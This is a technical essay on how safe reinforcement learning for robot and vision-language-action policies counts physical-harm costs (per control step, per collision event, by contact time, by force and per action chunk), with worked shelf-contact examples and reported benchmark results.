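# Counting physical-harm costs for robot policies by control step, collision event, episode and contact time

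## Harm costs, budgets and the contact record

Safe reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to do a task while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. In robotics, the system is a policy, a function (today usually a neural network) that maps what the robot senses to what it should do next. The harm is mostly physical, such as an arm knocking a glass off a shelf or dragging its elbow along a cupboard door. To limit this harm, we have to express it as a number, which depends on how we count. A two-second scrape can count as forty violations if we count every control step in contact, or as one if we count the whole collision once.

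Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output robot actions. Like any robot policy, a VLA works in a loop. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle: sensors measure the body and its surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller turns it into commands, motors apply them, and new measurements inform the next decision.

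A control step is one decision or command of the policy. On many robots it has a fixed duration. For example, each control step lasts 0.05 s if the policy runs at 20 Hz. In other settings a step has no fixed duration. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings, and each step in those tests is one discrete move (go forward, turn, stop).

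An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the robot finishes or reaches a limit. Pham and colleagues end an episode when the agent issues a stop or has made 500 moves. SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks from *VLSA* (2025), limits episodes to 300 steps in three of its four task groups and 550 in the group of long tasks.

During training, the policy receives a reward, a number that reflects success at the task. It also receives a cost, a non-negative number that is zero unless the policy breaks a safety condition. The simplest cost is 1 at each step with harmful contact and 0 at every other step. Engineers keep cost and reward separate so that they can set a limit on harm without first deciding how much task success a collision is worth.

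### The budget as a formula

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which dates from Altman (1999), according to *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a world by its states, the actions available in them, a reward, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget:

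$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right] \le d, \qquad c_t \ge 0.$$

Here π is the policy, t numbers the steps of an episode from 0, T is the number of steps, and r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t. The symbol 𝔼_π means the average over the episodes the policy might produce, weighted by their probability. The problem is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average total cost does not exceed the budget d. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA under a budget of this kind.

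The budget d limits the average cost over episodes. With d = 10, a policy that touches nothing in nine episodes out of ten and incurs a cost of 100 in the tenth meets the budget exactly. A policy can also satisfy the budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

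*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the plain sum of costs, as above. Other versions of the formula, including the one in the 2023 paper, multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor, often a little below 1, so later contacts add less to the total. With γ = 0.99, a contact at step 450 adds about 0.01, compared with 1 for the same contact at step 0.

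The formula does not specify what c_t measures or how long a step lasts. Without both, a budget of 10 could mean ten brief taps, half a second of scraping at 20 Hz, or, if the cost is a flag that adds at most 1 per episode, no limit.

### Two policies and a shelf

Every count is computed from a contact record, which logs whether harmful contact was present at each control step of an episode. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores VLAs on safety as well as task success, records each episode's step size (0.05 s in its example) and a list of contacts for every step. Each entry gives the two bodies that touched and the force between them, for instance the last link of the arm against the table at 12.4 N.

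Whether 12.4 N counts as harmful is a separate decision, and it can change the results substantially. Fan and colleagues set the ceiling at 200 N. When they rescored the same recordings with a ceiling of 100 N, the average share of episodes that passed every safety check on LIBERO, a widely used set of tabletop tasks, fell from 78.1% to 60.9%. Pham and colleagues use no force threshold. Their simulator flags a collision whenever an obstacle makes it shorten a forward move. The following example assumes that the harmful contacts have already been identified and covers only how to count them.

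An arm runs at 20 Hz for 30 s near a shelf, which makes 600 control steps, numbered 0 to 599. Two policies produce these records:

- Policy A scrapes the shelf during steps 100 to 139, then taps it for one step each at steps 300, 303 and 450.
- Policy B taps the shelf for one step at steps 50, 100, 150 and so on up to 500.

The taps are realistic. In episodes where contact force exceeded Fan and colleagues' ceiling, the longest continuous stretch above it had a median length of one control step on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks. A's two-second scrape is longer than a typical force violation, but a robot that gets stuck against something can easily produce a scrape that long.

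There are four common units for such a record. Pham and colleagues define the first two in nearly these words:

- Collision steps: the number of control steps during which harmful contact is present.
- Collision events: the number of unbroken runs of collision steps, after any rule for merging short gaps.
- Contact time: the seconds of the episode spent in harmful contact.
- Episode flag: 1 if the episode contains any violation, 0 if it contains none.

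Applied to the two records, with no merging of gaps, they give these totals.

| Unit | Policy A | Policy B | Worse policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision steps | 43 | 10 | A |
| Collision events | 4 | 10 | B |
| Contact time | 2.15 s | 0.5 s | A |
| Episode flag | 1 | 1 | tie |

A has 43 contact steps, 40 from the scrape and 3 from the taps, so its contact time is 43 × 0.05 s = 2.15 s. The scrape and the three taps are separate events, which makes 4. Only two contact-free steps separate the taps at steps 300 and 303, so a rule that merged contacts across gaps that short would reduce A's count to 3 events. In B, each tap is one step and one event.

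A is 4.3 times as bad as B by steps and by time, but B is 2.5 times as bad as A by events, and the flag is the same for both. Steps and time give the same ratio because every step lasts 0.05 s. The ratios differ when two robots run at different control rates. For agents like those of Pham and colleagues, whose moves have no fixed duration, a count of collision steps does not convert into seconds.

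I don't think either ranking is wrong. A probably does more harm if the harm comes from abrasion, and B does more if it comes from the moment of impact.

The choice of unit also changes which policies a budget permits. Suppose each policy repeats its record in every episode, so that its average cost equals the total in the table. A budget of 20 collision steps permits B but not A, while a budget of 20 collision events permits both. A budget of 5 collision events permits A but not B, and a budget of 5 collision steps permits neither. An engineer who copies the number 5 from one project to another without its unit can therefore permit a different set of policies.

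### Which clock sets the step

The table also depends on what "step" means, because a simulated robot runs on three clocks at once and papers use the word for a tick of any of them.

The fastest is the physics step, the increment by which a simulator advances its model of the world. Robosuite, a simulation package for robot arms, advances 0.002 s at a time by default, according to *SAIL* (2025). The demonstration data in *SAIL* has one action every 0.05 s, so one control step covers 25 physics steps. With the same settings, the example arm's 30 s would contain 15,000 physics steps.

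Physics steps are a poor unit for cost because changing the simulator's settings can change their number even when the robot behaves the same way. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), all four robots run at 50 Hz, with one policy update every 0.02 s. Three of them use four physics steps of 0.005 s per update, and the fourth uses ten of 0.002 s. With a cost of 1 for every physics step in contact, the fourth robot would accumulate two and a half times as much cost as the others for touching a wall for the same length of time.

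The contact record still depends on the physics clock. If the log marks a contact at a control step whenever any of its 25 physics steps had one, a tap in the table may have lasted anywhere from 0.002 s to 0.05 s, and the contact times of 2.15 s and 0.5 s are upper bounds. If the log uses only the last physics step of each control step, it omits a 0.01 s knock in the middle of a control step.

Control steps vary considerably in length. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) simulates one robot with 501 physics steps and 3 policy commands per second, so each control step lasts a third of a second and covers 167 physics steps. A single robot can also have two candidates for "the control step". In *CoFreeVLA* (2026), the VLA updates at 10 Hz while a low-level controller runs at 30 Hz. A log of controller steps therefore has three entries for every VLA decision,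 and for a sustained contact, a cost summed over that log is about three times as large as one summed over VLA decisions.

The coarsest time step is the action chunk. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), many VLAs output a sequence of future actions from a single observation, which means fewer decisions and smoother movement. Training methods for such models often treat each chunk as one step. In *BEE* (2026), the index t counts chunk boundaries, and in *StructRL* (2026), an episode is a list of chunks, each with its own reward. *PAC-ACT* (2026) collects the reward at every environment step, adds it up within the chunk, and updates the policy on complete chunks.

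These formulas apply to rewards. A cost counted by chunk needs its own rule for what happens inside a chunk, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice between counting steps and counting events. With chunks of 10 control steps, the first chunk covers steps 0 to 9 and the episode has 60 chunks. The two shelf records then give the following results.

| Cost of one chunk | Policy A | Policy B |
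|---|---|---|
| Number of collision steps in it | 43 | 10 |
| 1 if it contains any collision step | 6 | 10 |
| 1 if its last control step is a collision step | 4 | 0 |

The first rule treats cost the way *PAC-ACT* treats reward, and loses nothing. Under the second rule, the long scrape counts as only 4 chunks and the taps at steps 300 and 303 fall into the same chunk. B is then the worse policy, though the designer may still think of the total as a sum over steps.

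The third rule is easy to adopt by accident. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) describes a training loop in which the simulator executes a chunk and returns the observation from the final timestep. Computing the cost from that observation alone applies the third rule. B's cost is then 0, even though it hits the shelf ten times, because every tap falls on the first step of a chunk. If the chunk boundaries came one step later, every tap would fall on the last step and B's cost would be 10.

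A log with one entry per control step is worth saving even when the policy trains on chunks. Anyone can use the log to compute chunk totals later under any rule, but no one can reconstruct the log from those totals.

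## Summing cost over control steps and over contact time

Let h_t be the simplest cost at step t, 1 with harmful contact and 0 without. Its sum over an episode is the number of collision steps, and multiplying each term by the length of the step, Δt, gives the contact time:

$$C_{\text{steps}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} h_t, \qquad C_{\text{time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} h_t\,\Delta t = \Delta t \cdot C_{\text{steps}}.$$

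The last equality requires Δt to be constant throughout the episode. The two sums then differ only by a constant factor and always rank policies the same way. At 20 Hz, a budget of 20 collision steps permits the same policies as a budget of 1 s. Seconds have a small advantage because a reader can interpret them without knowing the control frequency.

The constant matters when an engineer adds the sum to another cost. At the shelf, policy A has 43 collision steps (2.15 s) in 4 events, and policy B has 10 collision steps (0.5 s) in 10 events. If the total cost is collision steps plus events, A's total is 47 and B's is 20. If it is seconds plus events, A's total is 6.15 and B's is 10.5. The ranking reverses because adding steps to events counts one event as much as 0.05 s of contact, while adding seconds to events counts it as much as 1 s.

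Some robots have control steps of uneven length, for instance when a large model takes longer on some decisions than on others. The log then has to record the duration of each step, and each step's cost has to be multiplied by its duration before summing.

### Weighting contact by force

With a limit of 200 N, a yes-or-no cost treats a contact of 201 N and an impact of 500 N alike, as Fan and colleagues point out. Let F_t be the contact force at step t and F_lim the limit. Two sums take force into account:

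$$E = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \max(0,\; F_t - F_{\text{lim}})\,\Delta t, \qquad J = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} F_t\,\Delta t.$$

E and J are both measured in newton-seconds. E is the force above the limit, summed over time, so it grows with the size and duration of the excess. J is the impulse, which has no threshold and equals the change in momentum that the force produces. For example, an impulse of 2 N·s sets a free 1 kg object moving at 2 m/s.

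Suppose that policy A presses on the shelf with 220 N in each of its 43 collision steps, and policy B strikes it with 450 N in each of its 10. The force limit is 200 N.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Worse policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact time | 2.15 s | 0.5 s | A |
| Impulse | 473 N·s | 225 N·s | A |
| Force above the limit, summed over time | 43 N·s | 125 N·s | B |
| Highest force | 220 N | 450 N | B |

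The impulse agrees with contact time here because A's contacts last so much longer. This dependence on duration makes impulse a poor cost by itself. An arm that rests on a table with 5 N for 10 s accumulates 50 N·s, while a 500 N blow that lasts one control step accumulates 25 N·s. A policy trained to keep impulse low would learn to avoid resting its arm before it learned to avoid the blow. Subtracting the limit from the force removes the problem, since the resting arm then costs nothing and the blow costs 15 N·s, but the result depends heavily on the chosen limit.

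A related quantity is the sum of force over control steps, without multiplying by Δt. The sum is in newtons, but it can't be compared to a force limit because the same push gives twice the total at twice the control frequency. ManiSkill-HAB, a set of simulated household tasks, caps cumulative collision force in the kilonewton range. Fan and colleagues chose not to use these caps because their own limits apply to the peak force at a single step.

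Their Violation Severity Index does not include duration. For contact force, it rises linearly from 0 at 200 N to 1 at 400 N and stays at 1 above that, and each episode gets the score of its worst violation. A would score 0.1 and B 1, however long either policy stayed in contact.

Any cost that uses force also needs better data than a yes-or-no cost. Fan and colleagues warn that MuJoCo, the physics engine they used in their tests, resolves contact once per step, which smooths short, high peaks, so the size of those peaks depends partly on the engine. Suppose an object receives an impulse of 2 N·s in a knock that lasts 5 ms, at an average force of 400 N. If the simulator spreads the knock over 20 ms, the average force is 100 N. The impulse is still 2 N·s, but the force above a 200 N limit, summed over time using these averages, drops from 1 N·s to zero.

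Logging only the highest force in each control step can overstate the impulse. If the code multiplies that force by 0.05 s, the 5 ms knock at 400 N becomes 20 N·s, ten times the true value. Adding up force times duration at every physics step and storing the total once per control step avoids this error.

Force measurements may not be available on real hardware. Fan and colleagues ran 40 trials on an SO-101, a cheap arm with no joint-torque or wrist-force sensing, so they had to drop every force rule. They scored only whether the arm moved other objects or let the held object slip, and an author judged both from video.

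### What SafeVLA adds up

Zhang and colleagues sum cost by control step, over several kinds of violation at once. (Their SafeVLA and Fan and colleagues' SafeVLA-Bench are separate projects by different teams.) Their simulated robot drives through furnished houses and has an arm. It has to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn. Five safety rules apply:

- Corner: the robot collides in a spot where it can reach only a small share of the surrounding floor.
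- Dangerous equipment: the robot touches and disturbs an object on a list of hazards, such as a handsaw.
- Blind spot: the robot collides with something that it saw a moment ago but that is outside its current view.
- Fragile collection: the robot touches and disturbs an object in a dense cluster.
- Critical point: the robot disturbs an unstable object, such as a knife balanced on a table edge. The simulator finds these by giving every object a tiny push and noting which ones move.

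The corner and dangerous-equipment rules depend on a single state and action, and each costs 1 at every step that breaks it. The blind-spot, fragile-collection and critical-point rules depend on a sequence of steps, and each costs 1 at the last step of the offending sequence and 0 before that. Zhang and colleagues describe this way of placing the cost as a starting point and leave better schemes to later work. They then add everything up:

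$$CC = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \left(c_{1,t} + c_{2,t} + c_{3,t} + c_{4,t} + c_{5,t}\right).$$

CC is the cumulative cost of an episode with L steps. Each term in the bracket is the cost at step t under one of the five rules.

The bracket adds up all five rules, so one collision can cost more than 1. If the robot backs out of a narrow corner into a door it passed a few steps earlier, it breaks both the corner rule and the blind-spot rule, and the step costs 2. If it keeps pushing at the door for ten steps, the corner rule adds 10. The blind-spot rule adds 1 if the ten steps form one sequence and 10 if each step forms its own. The total is 11 or 20, while the contact record holds ten collision steps in a single event.

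Adding rules increases the overlap. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 propose new rules from recordings of unsafe behaviour to check whether their five had missed anything important. The original five already caught 99.21% of the violations of a new rule about doors and all the violations of a new rule about walls. This is reassuring about coverage, but adding the door rule to the sum as a sixth cost would count almost every door collision at least twice.

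The cost also can't be converted into contact time, because the robot's actions have no stated duration. The robot chooses among 20 discrete actions, such as moving its base 20 cm, turning it 6° or 30°, or shifting its arm 2 cm. A total of 12 means that one unit of cost was added twelve times during an episode of up to 600 actions.

Zhang and colleagues compared their integrated safety approach (ISA) with FLaRe, an earlier method that fine-tunes the same starting model for task success alone. They trained ISA under a budget of 20% of FLaRe's final cost.

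| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, ISA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, ISA | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 0.822 | 0.865 | 12.356 | 1.854 | 85.0% |
| Pick up an object | 0.912 | 0.928 | 7.076 | 0.372 | 94.7% |
| Find it, then pick it up | 0.605 | 0.637 | 43.364 | 8.084 | 81.4% |

ISA was both safer and slightly more successful on all three tasks. The paper reports an average cost reduction of 83.58%, which matches the fall in the summed cost of the three tasks, from 62.796 to 10.310. The mean of the last column is 87.0%. The find-and-pick-up task supplies 69% of FLaRe's total, so it has the most influence on the 83.58% figure. Elsewhere the paper gives ISA's cost on that task as 8.984, but only 8.084 reproduces the reported percentage.

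A breakdown by rule reveals what the total consists of.

| Rule | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, ISA |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| Fragile collection | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Overall | 12.010 | 1.770 |

Corners and blind spots make up 96% of FLaRe's cost, so the fall in the total is almost entirely a fall in bumping into things while driving around. The cost for dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all five rules, which is true against the model they started from (0.218 for dangerous equipment) but not against FLaRe. The increase may be noise. If the breakdown comes from the 200 test houses of the object-finding task, whose totals it nearly matches, the increase is from 4 charges to 13.

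The sum hides this because every cost equals 1. One step of contact with a handsaw adds the same cost as one step stuck against a wall, and a robot can spend a hundred steps stuck against a wall. Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs on purpose, since the severity of an accident depends on the setting (breaking glassware in a laboratory is worse than dropping a cup at home), and their method would accept weighted costs. Without weights, though, the per-step sum mostly measures how long the robot stays stuck. In their plot of test episodes, FLaRe's worst episode total was more than 35 times ISA's, which fits that reading.

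### Charging for near misses

A cost can also start before any harm occurs. In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 66 simulated tabletop scenarios with hazards such as heated cookware, fragile neighbouring objects and narrow gaps between two arms. For each type of hazard k, the simulator computes a safety score q_k at every step. The score is a margin, such as the allowed force minus the measured force, or the distance to a hot region minus the smallest safe distance. A negative score is a violation, a score between 0 and a chosen value ε_k is a warning, and anything higher is safe.

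Cost begins at the edge of the warning zone and keeps growing through it:

$$c_k(s_t) = g_k\big(\max(0,\; \epsilon_k - q_k(s_t))\big), \qquad CC = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, c_k(s_t).$$

The function g_k never decreases as its input grows, and w_k is the weight of hazard k. Suppose the allowed force is 50 N, ε is 10 N, the weight is 1 and g leaves its input unchanged. A contact of 41 N has a margin of 9 N and a cost of 1. A contact of 56 N has a margin of −6 N and a cost of 16.

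One step at 56 N therefore costs as much as sixteen steps at 41 N, although only the 56 N contact breaks the limit. This is the reason Lyu and colleagues report a second number. Cumulative cost measures how much risk has built up, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the risk came as a short spike or over a long stretch. Their risk exposure time (RET) counts the steps on which at least one hazard is in its warning or violation zone:

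$$RET = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists k:\; q_k(s_t) < \epsilon_k\big].$$

In the example, the exposure time is 1 step for the 56 N contact and 16 steps for the lighter ones. The name can be misleading, because a robot that hovers near a hot pan without touching it has a long exposure time but no contact time.

When hazards overlap, cumulative cost adds up all of them, as Zhang and colleagues' cost does, while RET counts the step once. Lyu and colleagues describe an episode in which an arm lifts a pot and completes the task. Force was in its warning zone for about 5% of the episode, heat for 40%, and closeness to a boundary for 60%, including a short crossing of the hard limit. These shares add up to 105%, but the arm was in at least one of the zones for only 62% of the episode. A count of violation events would have recorded only the short crossing.

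Across whole sets of episodes, Lyu and colleagues report only the cumulative cost, in a normalised form (their summary score divides it by the number of steps). They tested four policies fully:

| Policy | Safe successes | Unsafe successes | Unsafe failures | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| RDT | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DP | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
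| ACT | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Heat was the hardest hazard, with costs of 0.26 for OpenVLA-oft and 0.54 for ACT, and errors in the order of actions were the easiest, at 0.14 and 0.29.

The cost puts the four policies in the same order as their rates of safe success, so here it adds little to a ranking by a simple count of safe episodes. Lyu and colleagues leave RET out of the overall comparison because they find cumulative cost the more stable signal for ranking. The evidence for RET is therefore a single episode. That episode is good evidence that duration describes risk better than a trigger does, but it doesn't show whether ranking by exposure time would reorder the policies.

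### How long violations last

The choice between summing steps and counting events matters only if violations differ in length. Fan and colleagues measured violation lengths in 22,500 simulated episodes at 20 Hz, 14,400 from LIBERO and 8,100 from RoboCasa-365. They reconstructed the safety margin at every step and found the longest unbroken run in violation. The rates in this table cover the episodes to which each rule applies, and the other columns give medians over the episodes that broke it.

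| Rule broken | Tasks | Episodes in violation | Share of steps in violation | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force above 200 N | LIBERO | 12.2% | 0.8% | 1 step |
| | RoboCasa-365 | 40.3% | 1.6% | 4 steps |
| Another object moved over 5 mm | LIBERO | 9.7% | 31.1% | 42 steps |
| | RoboCasa-365 | 4.7% | 19.6% | 47 steps |
| Held object tilted over 15° | LIBERO | 13.4% | 7.1% | 24 steps |
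| | RoboCasa-365 | 46.9% | 17.0% | 57 steps |
| Arm touches itself | LIBERO | 1.9% | 5.4% | 20 steps |
| | RoboCasa-365 | 3.6% | 2.4% | 8 steps |

Force violations are mostly over within 0.2 s, while a displaced object stays displaced for more than two seconds. If we added a cost of 1 for each step on which a rule was violated on LIBERO, a typical displaced object would cost about 42 and a typical force violation about 1. Displaced objects would then make up most of the total, although force violations occur in more episodes. However, in a tenth of the LIBERO episodes with a force violation, the force was above the ceiling for at least 16.7% of the steps, which suggests the arm was pressing or jammed against something.

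The long runs for displacement come partly from how Fan and colleagues define it. They measure how far each object is from where it started, so an object that the arm nudges by 8 mm stays in violation until the episode ends or something pushes it back. This causes no problem in their own scoring, which uses only the worst margin of the episode, but it would in a per-step sum. If an arm nudges a bowl at step 50 of a 300-step episode, the bowl is out of place for 250 steps and the cost is 250. If the arm makes the same nudge at step 250, the cost is only 50, even though the bowl moves just as far.

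Training on such a cost would also encourage odd behavior. Once the bowl has moved, every later step adds 1 to the cost whatever the arm does, unless the arm ends the episode or risks another collision by pushing the bowl back. A policy could lower its cost by leaving the risky part of the task until last.

A better cost charges for the movement itself. Let D_t be the farthest that the object has been from its starting point up to step t, with D_0 = 0. Charging only the increase at each step gives

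$$c_t = D_t - D_{t-1}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} c_t = D_{T-1}.$$

The terms in between cancel, so the bowl's total cost is 8 mm no matter when the nudge happens. A simpler rule adds a cost of 1 at the step where the object has first moved more than 5 mm. Zhang and colleagues' rule for unstable objects is similar, since a falling knife adds a cost of 1 at the end of the sequence and nothing while it lies on the floor. A cost per second makes sense, however, for an object that stays dangerous where it ends up, such as a pan handle left sticking out over the edge of a stove.

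### Ignoring one-step contacts

Many force violations last a single step and might be noise, so Fan and colleagues tested the effect of dropping them. They rescored the same episodes, counting a force violation only if the force stayed above 200 N for at least two consecutive steps (100 ms). This removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365.

The share of unsafe episodes fell from 18–28% to 10–22% among the fifteen LIBERO policies with success rates above 90%. On RoboCasa-365, the share of successful episodes that were unsafe fell from 38–56% to 26–46%.

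The ranking of policies also changed. Fan and colleagues compared the old and new rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For the rate of safe episodes, τ was 0.72. The best policy stayed the same in only 7 of 15 comparisons across task groups and metrics. Raising the force limit from 200 N to 500 N gave a τ of 0.68. The minimum duration therefore affects the ranking about as much as a large change in the force limit, and a benchmark that applies a minimum duration should state it just as clearly.

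It is hard to know how many of the one-step violations are real, because the physics engine may have inflated some of them. But a real knock against a hard surface is also short, so a rule that ignores single steps discards it along with the artefacts. Fan and colleagues kept peak force as their main measure and used the two-step rule as a sensitivity check.

Safety standards for people combine force and duration more carefully. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, separates transient contact, where the robot strikes a body part that is free to move away, from quasi-static contact, where it clamps or presses a body part that cannot move away. Fan and colleagues take a factor of two between the transient and quasi-static force limits from the specification, and use it to set 400 N as the point where a violation of their 200 N ceiling counts as severe.

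The same factor could support a rule with two ceilings, in which a long contact may not exceed 200 N and a short one may not exceed 400 N. Here is how three contacts fare if "long" means at least two control steps:

| Contact | Any step above 200 N | Two steps in a row above 200 N | Two ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 N for one step | violation | no violation | no violation |
| 300 N for ten steps | violation | violation | violation |
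| 500 N for one step | violation | no violation | violation |

The two-ceiling rule assigns no cost to a light knock but still counts a hard one, which the two-step rule misses. Two control steps is only a placeholder for the boundary between transient and longer contact. For contact with people, that boundary and the force limits for each part of the body should come from the safety standards, including the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the general standard for industrial robots. The human limits are only a rough stand-in for furniture and crockery, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge; a wine glass, for example, can break far below 200 N.

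### Which harms grow with contact time

Summing over time suits harms that worsen the longer contact lasts, most clearly crushing. A finger trapped under a robot arm is injured more with each second, and summing the force above a limit over time accounts for both how hard and how long the arm presses.

Scraping damage grows with time only while the surfaces slide. A scrape removes material roughly in proportion to the force times the distance slid, so the cost that fits best is force times sliding speed, summed over time. Dragging an elbow along a cupboard door for two seconds does about twice the damage of dragging it for one second at the same speed and force. An arm that comes to rest against the door adds contact time but no new scratches.

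Heat also builds up with contact time, and force hardly affects it. A gripper that brushes a hot pan may be unharmed, while one that rests on it for ten seconds may melt a fingertip. Contact time alone is a reasonable cost here, and a warning zone like Lyu and colleagues' can start adding cost early.

A sharp impact does its damage in a few milliseconds, and the damage depends on the peak force or energy of the blow. At 20 Hz the impact spans one or two control steps, so a per-step sum gives it a cost of 1 or 2 however hard it is. A 200-step lean against a wall gets a cost of 200, at least 100 times as much. For impacts, it is better to count each blow once and scale its cost by peak force if the force data are good enough.

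A glass breaks only once, so a cost that keeps accumulating while the robot touches the pieces measures the duration of contact rather than further breakage. OopsieVerse, a simulated benchmark from Fan and colleagues, handles this by tracking damage per object. It converts contact forces and temperature changes into losses on a health scale from 0 to 100, and counts an episode as safe only if every object stays above 95. A long scrape can lower an object's health gradually, and a single blow can reduce it to 0, at which point the cost stops accumulating.

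## Counting distinct collision events

An event count charges each blow once, by adding a cost only at the step where contact begins. The algorithm goes through the contact record in order and stores one fact, whether the previous step had contact:

- If this step has contact and the previous one had none, an event starts and the count goes up by 1.
- If both steps have contact, the event continues and the count stays the same.
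- If this step has no contact, any open event ends.

Let z_t be h_t from the previous section, after any rule for merging or filtering contacts. The cost of starting an event, or onset cost, is

$$c_t = z_t\,(1 - z_{t-1}), \qquad z_{-1} = 0, \qquad N_{\text{events}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t.$$

The product is 1 only if step t has contact and step t−1 has none. For the two shelf records, the sum gives the same 4 and 10 events as before.

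Because z_{-1} is 0, an episode that starts with the robot touching something has a collision event at step 0. If the reset placed the arm against a shelf, the policy did not cause that contact. Setting z_{-1} to 1 for that episode removes the event.

The onset cost depends on the previous step, whereas the cost in a CMDP depends only on the current state and action. Two identical camera images of an elbow against a door can therefore have costs of 1 and 0. To fix this, the state has to include z_{t−1}, at least for the network that predicts future cost.

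### Merging short gaps

An arm that drags along a door may lose contact for a step or two and touch again. Most people would call this one collision, so many event counts ignore gaps up to some length. If g is the longest gap to ignore, in control steps, a new event needs g + 1 clear steps before it:

$$c_t = h_t \prod_{k=1}^{g+1} \left(1 - h_{t-k}\right), \qquad h_t = 0 \text{ for } t < 0.$$

With g = 0 this is the onset cost again. With g = 5, A's taps at steps 300 and 303 merge and its count falls to 3. Larger values of g have a bigger effect:

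| Longest gap merged | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 |
| 5 clear steps (0.25 s) | 3 | 10 |
| 48 clear steps (2.4 s) | 3 | 10 |
| 49 clear steps (2.45 s) | 3 | 1 |

B's taps are 49 contact-free steps apart, so raising the tolerance by one step merges its ten events into one and makes A the worse policy. A real robot's count would also fall as the tolerance rises, but more gradually, because its contacts are less regular.

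The window should be longer than a bounce and shorter than the time the robot needs to pull back and hit again. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s can retreat 2 cm and return in 0.16 s, so even a window of 0.25 s can hide a genuine second knock. The window should also be in seconds, since five steps last 0.25 s at 20 Hz and 0.5 s at 10 Hz. (At a low control frequency, separate taps can also fall into neighbouring steps and merge without any rule.)

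### Different conditions for starting and ending

Force readings that hover around the limit split one press into several events. Suppose the limit is 200 N and an arm presses on the shelf with 210, 195, 205, 190 and 215 N in five successive steps. A single threshold counts three events. If an event starts above 200 N but ends only when the force drops below 150 N, the press counts as one. Merging events separated by a single step would also give one event here, but only the two thresholds would still do so if the force stayed at 190 N for a whole second mid-press.

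The conditions for starting and ending an event can also be durations. Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, drove groups of three small cars in simulation and on a physical track. An overhead camera locates the physical cars, and its errors can make two cars appear to overlap when they don't. An event therefore starts only after 3 consecutive steps of overlap (0.3 s) and ends only after 5 consecutive clear steps (0.5 s).

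The ending condition merges contacts separated by up to 4 clear steps, while the starting condition removes brief contacts from the count. At the shelf, 0.3 s is six control steps, so A would have one event, the scrape, and B would have none. That is reasonable when a brief overlap is probably a camera error, but for an arm with reliable contact data it would discard real knocks, as the two-step rule in the previous section does.

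### One event per object

If an arm sweeps along ten jars and touches each one before it leaves the previous one, a single record for the whole robot contains one event, while separate records for each jar contain ten in total. A separate record for each pair of touching bodies can give too many events, because two gripper fingers that pinch one jar would count as two. For most tasks, the best compromise is to group the bodies by object, run the algorithm on each object's record, and merge gaps only within a record. A knock on a cup 0.1 s after a knock on the shelf then remains a separate event.

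Some traffic benchmarks go further and limit how often they count collisions between the same two vehicles. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), which tests simulated traffic around a self-driving car, counts repeated overlap between the same pair only at the first collision step. Read literally, this rule allows one event per pair in each scenario. If it were applied to the arm and the shelf, A and B would both score 1, and the count would be no more informative than an episode flag.

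A chain of collisions needs its own counting rule. Suppose the robot's elbow tips a bottle, and half a second later the bottle knocks over a glass. A record of robot contacts has one event, because the robot touched only the bottle. A record that includes contacts between objects has two, or three if it includes the glass hitting the table. One event is the right count if the budget limits mistakes, but two fits better if it limits breakages. To count breakages, the simulator can mark an object as disturbed once the robot has moved it, then count that object's first collision with each of the other objects. It has to leave out ordinary contact with the table, or every bottle the robot nudges would produce an extra event.

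Collision counts should also account for fault. *ReactSim-Bench* counts a crash with the self-driving car only if the other vehicle caused it, and ignores the crash if the other vehicle had stopped or the self-driving car was behind the other vehicle. Counts for a robot arm need a similar exception for when a person walks into the arm while it is standing still.

The onset formula counts contact that is still present at the last step, because it adds the cost when contact starts. Code that counts events when they end will miss this contact. This is a serious bug, because an arm that gets stuck and presses until the time limit would have no events counted.

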